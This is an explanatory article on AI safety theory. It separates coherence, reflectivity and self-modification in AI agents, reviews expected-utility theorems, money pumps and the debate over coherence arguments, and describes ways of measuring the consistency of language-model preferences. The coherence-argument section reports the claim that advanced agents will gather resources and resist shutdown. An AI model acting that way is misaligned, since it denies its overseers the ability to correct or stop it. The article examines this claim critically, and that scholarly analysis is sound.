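# Coherence, reflectivity and self-modification as separate properties of AI agents

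## The three properties and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Examples include a chess program and a language model that reads and edits a user's files. Three properties of such agents are important in AI safety theory. An agent is *coherent* if its preferences are consistent across its choices. It is *reflective* if it can represent and reason about its own goals, beliefs and decision procedure. It *self-modifies* when it changes what determines its own later behaviour, such as its code.

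The definitions of the three properties don't require them to occur together, though discussions of advanced AI often picture a system with all three, and some writers argue that growing capability brings them together. The distinction matters in practice because the main theoretical results rest on different assumptions. For example, a theorem about agents that maximize expected utility implies little about a language model whose choices contradict one another, and a theorem about which changes an agent would make to its own goals doesn't apply to a program that cannot modify itself.

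### Agents, policies and utilities

The usual formal picture comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use a very general version of it. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent picks an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which is whatever the agent observes, possibly including a reward. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history:

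$$\pi : (\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E})^{*} \to \mathcal{A}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of percepts, and the star stands for sequences of any finite length. The rule takes in the whole history, not just the present situation, so a single policy can include remembering things, learning from them and behaving differently next week.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers it. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each step has a utility $u_t$ between 0 and 1, and the whole history has utility $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}u_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) makes later steps count for less. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot believes the motorway has a 90% chance of getting it there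 on time (utility 1) and a 10% chance of leaving it in a jam (utility 0.2). The motorway's expected utility is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.92$. If the side streets offer a certain 0.85, a robot that maximizes expected utility takes the motorway. The probabilities are the robot's own beliefs, so it can maximize expected utility perfectly and still get stuck in a jam.

A programmer may have typed the numbers into the agent. But they need not appear inside it, and an observer may find that some set of numbers fits what the agent does.

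### Coherence

In the strict sense, an agent is coherent if its preferences are consistent enough that it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. An agent that picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea is not coherent, because no assignment of utilities to the three drinks fits all three choices. An agent that takes an umbrella only when it rains is consistent, because its preferences stay the same when the weather changes. An agent can be coherent whether its preferences are good or bad.

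An agent can be partly coherent in several ways. It might rank outcomes consistently when they are certain but mishandle the odds when they are not. It might have orderly preferences about chess positions and none about anything else. Or it might be consistent most of the time. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tries to measure this last kind of partial coherence in language models. They write seven versions of a statement, from least to most worth choosing, and offer the model each version 20 times against the same fixed alternative. As the versions improve, the share of trials in which the model picks the statement should never fall. Shares of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fail the test because the fifth version does slightly worse than the fourth. A model's score is the proportion of these seven-point curves that contain no reversal. The test is harsh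 on small dips, but the score treats coherence as a matter of degree.

### Reflectivity

Reflectivity has parts too. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) lists four things a fully introspective system would do. It would build a model of its own computation, run that model on hypothetical inputs to predict its own behaviour, compare the predictions with what it actually did, and then modify itself to shrink the gap. The first three belong to reflectivity, and an agent could do them all without the fourth, which is the separate property of self-modification.

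An agent might predict its own answers well without knowing how it arrives at them, or represent its goals accurately but its beliefs badly. Its self-model can also be disconnected from the rest of the agent. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*, and *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) applies the idea to belief. In one of the paper's cases, an agent's self-assessment lacks the information that guides which conclusions the agent keeps. Such an agent can judge a conclusion to be poorly supported and still hold it. It has some reflectivity, but anyone who used its self-assessment to predict its conclusions would get them wrong.

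The existing terminology can be misleading because it merges reflectivity and self-modification, two properties that can occur separately. Programmers use "reflection" for a program's ability to both examine and alter its own structure. Similarly, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a definition of "reflectivity" from the AI literature that covers both analysing and rewriting.

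Reflectivity is a capacity of the agent as a whole, but *reflective stability* applies to a particular property of the agent. A property is reflectively stable if the agent would keep it when given the choice to change it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips. It would try to build only other paperclip maximizers, so its goal is stable. A satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility is good enough, may be willing to build a maximizer if it expects the results to be good enough. Satisficing is then not stable, however well the agent understands itself.

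### Self-modification

Everitt and colleagues represent self-modification by making each action a pair $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi_{t+1})$, where $\check a_t$ is what the agent does in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that always selects its current policy again is non-modifying. They treat changes to the utility function in the same way, with the agent selecting $u_{t+1}$ instead of $\pi_{t+1}$.

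The definition does not require intent. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer, since the rover's action changed its future policy. Work on "tiling", the question of which properties an agent would want its later versions to keep, uses a narrower definition. The Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* describes a predecessor that deliberately modifies a successor, where the two are usually the same agent at different times. A result about deliberate modification does not cover accidental cases like the rover's.

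Self-modification does not require improvement either. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection but keeps the same underlying algorithm. The example is slightly awkward because the virus's behaviour, apart from the disguise, does not change. It shows that the number of edits to a file does not measure how much an agent has changed.

Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. Real agents can modify only some of their parts, so the question of whether an agent can modify itself is incomplete unless it specifies which part. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into the range of hypotheses it can represent, its learning algorithm, its memory, its reward or utility interface, and the layer that decides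 which edits to accept. An agent might be able to edit its memory and none of the other parts. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, makes a similar division for language-model agents and treats the original pretraining as effectively fixed from the agent's point of view, even where the agent can edit a file describing its character.

### One system for each property

A simple chess program might look only one move ahead. It scores each position it can reach by adding up its pieces (nine points for a queen, five for a rook and so on) and subtracting the opponent's total. It then plays the move with the highest score, settling ties alphabetically. Because each position gets a single score, the program's preferences cannot run in a circle. It is coherent over chess positions, even though it plays badly. Coherence can also require weighing scores by probabilities, but this program never has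 to do that because the immediate results of its own moves are certain. The scoring rule is in its code, but the program has no representation of that rule *as its goal* and cannot reason about it. It also never changes its code, so it plays every game by the same rule.

A language model with frozen weights could have reflectivity alone. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns one piece of text into the next. Suppose this model has no memory between conversations and makes inconsistent choices, but reports accurately on its own reasoning, such as how sure it is of an answer or which considerations affected it. Ajayi and colleagues found such inconsistency in GPT-5.4 Nano, which avoided reversals on only 25.3% of curves with its reasoning mode off. They did not test its self-reports, so the combination is hypothetical, but it is not contradictory. A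 model that picks A over B about 60% of the time, for no discernible reason, could accurately predict that rate.

The last system is a short program that replaces a random character in its own source file with another random character, saves the file and restarts. This changes the code that determines its later behaviour, and usually breaks the program. The program doesn't rank anything, so it has no preferences that could be consistent. It also has no model of itself, because it treats its source file like any other text.

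Unlike the random program, some self-modifying systems must contain a description of themselves. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a system that can compute and carry out any prescribed edit to any part of its own source, if nobody hands it a copy of its code. The description must be complete enough for the system to regenerate the whole of itself from it. But a system can contain such a description without being reflective. A *quine*, a program of a line or two that prints its own source code, contains one and doesn't reason about anything. The theorem doesn't cover blind random change or edits by outsiders. It also leaves out agents that can edit only some of their parts, or that can open the file where their code is stored, which includes many practical cases.

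The *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, has all three properties. It can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, which requires reasoning about its own program.

### Being trained, learning, and changing oneself

An agent's behaviour can change without self-modification, as it does in ordinary training. Engineers choose the data and the objective, then run an optimization procedure that adjusts the weights. The agent does not choose the change. Everitt and colleagues leave this case out of their model, which covers an agent changing its own utility function but not someone else changing it back. New abilities are therefore not evidence of self-modification, as Eric Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute also points out.

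Learning is harder to classify. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it nudges one entry towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The agent generally takes the action with the highest entry, so as the table changes, it behaves differently in the same situation. Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning and its close relative SARSA make no policy modifications in their model, even though the agent appears to rewrite itself. The update rule is fixed from the start, so the same history always produces the same table and the same choice (or the same odds, if the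 agent explores at random). They define a policy as a map from *histories* to actions, and that map stays the same while the map from *situations* to actions changes. Confusion tends to arise because much of the reinforcement learning literature uses "policy" for the map from situations to actions.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would imply that no agent modifies itself, because any program that rewrites itself predictably can also be described from outside as one fixed function from histories to actions. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the distinction remains because choosing the next policy is one of the agent's *actions*. This suggests a practical test for real systems, which is whether anything the agent can choose to do would replace the rule by which it will choose later. A plain Q-learning agent can't do this, but it could if it were able to edit the file that holds its update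 rule.

The question of what counts as self-modification often arises with deployed language models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways systems depart from the conventional arrangement, in which developers train a model and then freeze it. Some systems spend extra computation on a hard problem, by sampling many answers or searching, and typically keep no lasting change. This is not self-modification under any definition. Other systems update their weights, prompts or memory while in use. If a fixed procedure makes those updates automatically, the system resembles Q-learning. If the agent decides what to write, it has begun to modify itself. Developers may also save data from deployment and use it to train a later model offline. This is ordinary training, although an agent that could steer what went into the data would indirectly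 influence the result.

The formal model helps least with memory files. We can treat the notes an agent leaves for itself as part of its history, which a fixed policy reads, or as part of the agent, so that writing them is self-modification. The second reading is safer for someone assessing a deployed agent, because an instruction the agent writes on Monday shapes what it does on Tuesday, and an inspector who looks only at the frozen weights will miss it.

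### The order of assessment

Judging a particular agent takes two steps. The first is to test whether, and to what degree, it has the property. The second, which people tend to skip, is to check whether it meets the assumptions of the theorem one wants to apply. For example, an agent that edits its own instructions modifies itself, but Everitt and colleagues' theorem on goal preservation may not cover it, because the theorem also assumes that the agent foresees the effects of its edits and judges them by its current utility function. Similarly, the Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for agents that approve a successor only on the basis of a formal proof, so it does not arise for an agent that never proves anything.

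Tests of real systems mostly measure how far a property holds, but a theorem's conditions either hold or fail. If a model avoids reversals on three quarters of its curves, we may not be able to draw any part of the theorem's conclusion about it, unless someone has proved a version that tolerates that much error.

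## Deciding what consistent choices establish about an agent

A coherent agent acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function. Writers on AI safety have concluded from this, for example, that an advanced agent will pursue its goals relentlessly, gather resources and resist being switched off. How much of that follows depends on the main theorem's assumptions and on which "outcomes" the agent's preferences are about.

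### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known result in 1944. It concerns *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes, such as a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. A guaranteed cup of tea is also a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome. We write $L \succsim M$ if the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$. If $M \succsim L$ also holds, the agent is indifferent between them. If it doesn't, the agent strictly prefers $L$, written $L \succ M$.

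The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either it strictly prefers one of them or it is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $M$ at least as much as $N$, then it likes $L$ at least as much as $N$.
- Continuity: small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. If $L \succ M \succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture is worse than $M$.
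- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes $\Omega$. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function $u$ from outcomes to numbers such that

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega\in\Omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

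where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. Both sums are expected utilities, so the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, meaning that $au+b$ works equally well for any positive $a$.

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. To assign utilities, we set $u(\text{tea})=1$ and $u(\text{water})=0$. We then offer the agent a choice between coffee and a lottery over tea and water, raising the chance of tea until it is indifferent. If that happens at 70%, then $u(\text{coffee})=0.7$. We can predict that the agent will choose coffee over an even chance of tea or water, because 0.7 is more than the lottery's expected utility of 0.5.

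The agent doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic. The numbers summarize its preferences, and if it breaks the axioms, no such function exists. People break them regularly. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The two choices differ only in the remaining 89% of cases, where both options pay \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires that this shared part make no difference.

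### A money pump

The theorem assumes that an agent satisfies the axioms. The usual reason for satisfying them is that an agent that breaks them can lose things it values. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for each improvement. It starts with A and pays 1 unit to trade A for C, another to trade C for B, and a third to trade B for A. It now holds A again and is 3 units poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost 300 units, even though it preferred to make every trade. No utility function fits these preferences, just as none fits the circular preferences among tea, coffee and water.

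A money pump requires more than a cycle of preferences. Someone has to offer the trades, the agent has to judge each trade separately without noticing that it has already held the item on offer, and its preferences have to be about which item it holds. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip.

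Many writers have turned money pumps into a general argument about AI, often called the coherence argument. Its first premise is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, and the conclusion is that they will act as expected-utility maximizers. Writers usually add that such maximizers will be *goal-directed*, in the intuitive sense of steering the world towards some result. Critics have attacked both the first premise and the added step about goals.

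### Why any behaviour maximizes something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, attacks the step from maximizing expected utility to having goals. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, and write $h$ for the history so far and $a$ for the agent's next action. Now define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets 1 at every step, which is the most it could get, and an agent that departs from $\pi$ gets less. So the policy perfectly maximizes this utility function, whatever the policy is. (If some actions end the process early, the function also has to give 0 at every step after a departure. Otherwise the agent might gain by departing once and lasting longer.)

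Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but it has no goal in any ordinary sense. It wouldn't guard its power supply, as a robot trying to twitch as many times as possible might. The agent in the money pump also maximizes a utility function, one that gives the highest utility to trading A for C, C for B and B for A.

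The axioms compare lotteries over outcomes, and here each outcome is an entire history of the world, including the agent's own actions. No two choices are between the same histories, so an observer can't see the agent rank the same pair in two different ways. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when we apply it to action histories. The axioms constrain behaviour more if outcomes are snapshots of the world, such as which fruit the agent has now, because the same snapshot can come up in many choices. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences are about snapshots, and snapshots leave out things that people care about, such as whether somebody kept a promise.

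Shah argues only that we can't infer goals from intelligence and the theorems. I think he is right, and the inference fails even for a very intelligent agent, which could predict the world accurately without using its predictions to choose what to do. Shah still accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems. He also expects an agent that maximizes an *explicitly represented* utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function somebody has written down has to be fairly simple.

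### Goals as the best prediction, and pressure towards coherence

We can't use Shah's construction to predict what the robot will do, because we have to know that before we can write down the utility function. Fernandez (2019) builds on this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, defining a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximizer.

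"Best" could mean quickest. Working through a chess program's code by hand would take far too long, so we predict its next move by asking what we would play if we wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot can simply print "twitch" repeatedly. One that models the whole world and searches for the action with the most utility would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez expects the comparison to favour a model with goals for chess programs and for most systems more intelligent than we are.

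In the comments on Fernandez's post, Shah objected that the definition is too broad. Many people's best model of their own laptop is that it is trying to do something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This objection is stronger against the version that depends on the observer's knowledge than against the one about program length. Another commenter pointed out that the definition is hard to use as a warning, because we would have to work out what a system does to find out whether a maximizer model fits it best, and by then we could check directly for the dangerous behaviour. Still, Fernandez's test distinguishes the twitching robot from the chess program, which the four axioms cannot do when outcomes are whole histories.

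Grace replies to Shah differently, granting that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but saying that what matters is how likely each kind of behaviour is. She also distinguishes between behaviour an observer could describe as coherent and an agent that is coherent given its actual preferences. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades for \$2 more to get morning classes, and then takes \$1 off for agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays \$6 for a membership that includes morning classes the user cannot attend. Some strange utility function fits those purchases. But if the program values gym access and money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

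According to Grace, changes that make an agent's choices more consistent will usually make it more goal-directed. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. Consistency also reduces waste, since an agent that works toward something one day and against it the next makes little progress.

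Grace's argument depends on the agent having real preferences inside it, apart from its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Only the second car contains a conflict that may end with the car driving off. The comparison is persuasive for couples because we can interview them. For a neural network, we would need some other way to identify the inner preferences, and the one Grace suggests, a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, is again a fact about behaviour.

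Even where the pressure exists, it may do little. Grace observes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her summary for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter, the prospect of that loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. Detecting the inconsistency takes some reflectivity, and altering the preferences is self-modification. So an agent with neither property is under no internal pressure to become coherent, although its developers may still fix it or more consistent competitors may displace it.

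Shah and Grace disagree less than their titles suggest. Shah argues that intelligence alone does not give an agent goals, while Grace describes what tends to happen to an agent that already has goals.

### What the cited theorems assume

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges the opening premise of the coherence argument, which writers often support by citing "coherence theorems". Thornley reviewed the cited results and found none showing that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies.

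| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected-utility maximization | They don't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs and leave preferences free |
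| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that rules out no circumstance | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Several readers complained that the title is wrong because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is plainly a theorem about coherence, but that is a dispute over a label. One can also prove a result from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent names a price, possibly negative, that it would pay for every swap between two situations, and no round trip has a positive total price. If it would pay to go from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, it would have to be paid to go from 3 back to 1, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump. But an agent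 that can price every swap can compare every pair of situations, so the proof assumes completeness from the start.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that he argues for completeness first and then uses it to derive the others. If the argument for completeness fails, his arguments for the other three lose a premise.

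### Agents that cannot compare everything

An agent can choose without having a preference, so having to choose does not make its preferences complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a two-stage procedure that fits much human behaviour. The person first sets aside every option that is worse than some other, then picks among the rest by a secondary rule, often partly at random. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by contrast, holds that agents need complete and transitive preferences to be able to choose actions.

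An agent can lack a strict preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*, and Thornley gives a test that tells these apart. An agent offered two pots of \$10 each will probably be indifferent, and if a dollar is added to one pot, it will take that one. Now suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. It prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but the extra dollar may not be enough to make it prefer the egg to the album. If it isn't, the agent has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and its preferences are incomplete. When a consistency test forces a language model to choose, an even split between two answers could therefore come from indifference or from a gap.

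A gap can leave the agent worse off. Suppose it holds A+ and somebody offers it B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. If somebody then offers it A for B, it may accept again, because it doesn't prefer B to A either. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this one could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. *Absolutist AI* (2023) notes that agents with incomplete preferences *may* pursue dominated strategies, but that nobody can show they must. Thornley proposes a rule that removes the possibility: the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it swapped it for B, and A is worse than A+. It therefore refuses the second swap and keeps the album, which it doesn't regard as worse than anything else it could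 have had.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving it with Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, by transitivity, so an agent that planned ahead would have taken X instead of facing two worse options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) developed a formal choice rule that gives the same protection.

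Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on a principle that the rule violates. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, so having once turned down A+ can't make it irrational to swap the album for the egg. This principle is debatable as a standard of rationality. It is harder to defend as a prediction about AI systems, which is what the coherence argument needs, because an agent with a memory can easily take past offers into account.

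### Replies to the rule

In a comment on Thornley's post, Charlie Steiner argued that an agent following the rule will eventually look, to an outside observer, as if it had complete preferences. Once the agent has given up A+ for B, it has to act as if it preferred B to A, and each choice it makes closes more of its gaps like this. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of choices, but added that it might take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, so the agent's memory is irrelevant. Thornley answered that we can't predict anything from behaviour alone until we have said what the preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla will want to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences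 of trades. Shah made the same point, which limits what either side can infer from watching an agent trade.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings had popularized the coherence argument, asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that steers the future, isn't an expected-utility maximizer and isn't dominated. He compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which escapes exploitation only because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that we can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap like the one between the egg and the album. This example meets the challenge logically, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an agent. One commenter expected an advanced agent to think about whether the egg or the album was worth more to it.

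The assumption that the agent knows which offers are coming is more vulnerable. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but can't compare X with Z, so its strict preferences aren't transitive. Given a choice between X and Z, it might take Z. It then pays a penny to swap Z for Y and another to swap Y for X, ending up with the X it could have had without paying. If it had foreseen the offers, it would have taken X at once. Thornley conceded that this money pump works on an agent without foresight, and that he had become less sure that foresight is a fair assumption when predicting advanced AI. So there may be some pressure towards transitive preferences after all. This does less to support the case for completeness, because complete preferences don't protect an agent from surprises either. An agent that passes up A because it expects to be offered A+ next will regret it if the next offer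 is worse than A.

The rule also had to change to handle uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down X for a better gamble, and the gamble goes badly. Somebody then offers it something slightly worse than X but much better than what it has. The original rule would make the agent refuse, which is absurd. Thornley therefore restricted the rule to cases where the agent hasn't learned the outcome of any gamble in the meantime.

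Giving up completeness doesn't mean giving up on utility functions. Robert Aumann, a founder of the theory of incomplete preferences, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, as *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) recalls. That paper belongs to a line of work that replaces the single function with a family of them, $\mathcal{U}$. In the simplest version,

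$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \ge \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega) \quad \text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

An agent with gaps in its preferences resembles a committee that prefers one option to another only when all its members do. One member might value the egg at 100, the album at 50 and a dollar at 1, and another might value the egg at 50 and the album at 100. Both prefer the egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but they disagree about whether A+ is better than the album (B). Such an agent should be represented by a set of utility functions, one for each member, and results that assume a single utility function don't automatically apply to it.

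### What coherence establishes by itself

If an agent's choices look consistent, it makes sense to ask what kind of outcome they are consistent about. Any behaviour can be described as consistent over whole histories, so consistency is informative only when it holds over something narrower, such as fruit, money or chess positions. We can then ask whether the agent has gaps in its preferences, whether some simple utility function predicts choices we haven't seen yet, and whether anyone can exploit the remaining inconsistencies. If a simple function does predict well, what it ranks matters more than the fact that it exists. A function that ranks chess positions gives no reason to expect the program to seize extra computers, but one that ranks states of the wider world might.

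Completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence don't require the agent to know anything about itself. They are all conditions on one relation, $\succsim$, between lotteries, so we need only the agent's rankings to check them. The chess program that looks one move ahead has orderly rankings and no self-model. If we added a part that described its scoring rule perfectly but had no influence on its moves, the program would gain some reflectivity, but its rankings would stay the same.

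The axioms don't mention an agent's ability to change itself either. An outcome can include a fact about the agent, such as "my code is different tomorrow", but the theorem allows the agent to rank it high or low, like any other outcome. The axioms also don't connect an agent's rankings at different times. An agent could prefer A to B on Monday, rewrite itself overnight and prefer B to A on Tuesday, with preferences that satisfy all four axioms on both days. A trader who knew about the change could profit from it. Showing that the agent would avoid the change requires further assumptions about whether it foresees the effects and which day's preferences it uses to judge them.

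## Measuring how consistent a language model's choices are

The axioms are conditions on an agent's rankings, so a test of coherence has to start by getting the agent to rank things. A tester can easily describe two outcomes to a language model, ask which it prefers, and repeat this with thousands of other pairs. Interpreting the answers is harder, because a model can be consistent on one kind of question and inconsistent on another.

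Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set the pattern for most later work. They assembled 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and presented them in pairs to 23 models. With the steps that later studies added, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect forced choices. The model sees two outcomes, A and B, and must answer with one letter.
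2. Ask again with the order swapped, and with other labels and wordings.
3. Fit a utility model, which gives each outcome a number so that the numbers explain the choices as well as possible.
4. Use those numbers to predict choices between pairs that the fit didn't use.
5. Count cycles, where the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x.
6. Change one quantity in an outcome at a time and check that the choices move in the right direction.
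7. Attach outcomes that the model ranks high or low to some other task, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Fitting a utility function and testing the fit

Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the fit has to allow for noise. Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between x and y, they divide the gap between the two means by the combined spread of the two curves:

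$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns $z$ into the probability that the model picks x. If x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, $z$ is 0.6 and the model should pick x about 73% of the time. The fitting program adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted shares match the observed ones as closely as possible. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would take many queries, so the program concentrates on pairs whose means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.

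Utilities can be fitted even to the choices of a model that answers at random, so they need to be tested on pairs held out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. The outcomes came from four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. In each domain, they held out 5% of the pairs (between 459 and 701) and fitted utilities to comparisons sampled from the rest. Across the 28 fits, one for each model and domain, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case.

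Guessing would get about half of the choices right, so this is a strong result. The model could easily have failed, because the outcomes are fixed descriptions that appear in many different pairs, whereas any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. Still, the score depends on the list of outcomes as well as on the model. Almost any sensible ranking predicts the choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact, so a list with few close pairs will inflate every model's score.

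A high score for one ranking also doesn't show whether two rankings would predict the model's choices better. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compared single and multiple rankings, using choices between every pair of items in four datasets (city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas), and found that multiple rankings predicted the choices better. Suppose a model judges some pairs of jokes by their wordplay and others by how surprising they are. A single utility function may predict most of its choices, but that function will blend the two criteria, which the model never does.

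Cycles are easier to interpret if we know how many to expect. Comparing three outcomes in pairs allows eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random and found cycles in fewer than 1% of them for the largest models. Random choice is an easy standard to beat, though. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, adds a stricter one. It simulates a chooser that follows the ranking fitted to the model, with random noise added, and counts its cycles. If the model produces no more cycles than this chooser, noise around a single ranking is enough to explain them.

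### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues mainly found that coherence rises with scale, which they mostly tracked through scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer preference cycles, and a utility function predicted their choices better. A linear readout of the models' internal activations could also recover the utilities, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the ranking isn't only a pattern in the answers, although a readout can recover information that the model never uses to choose.

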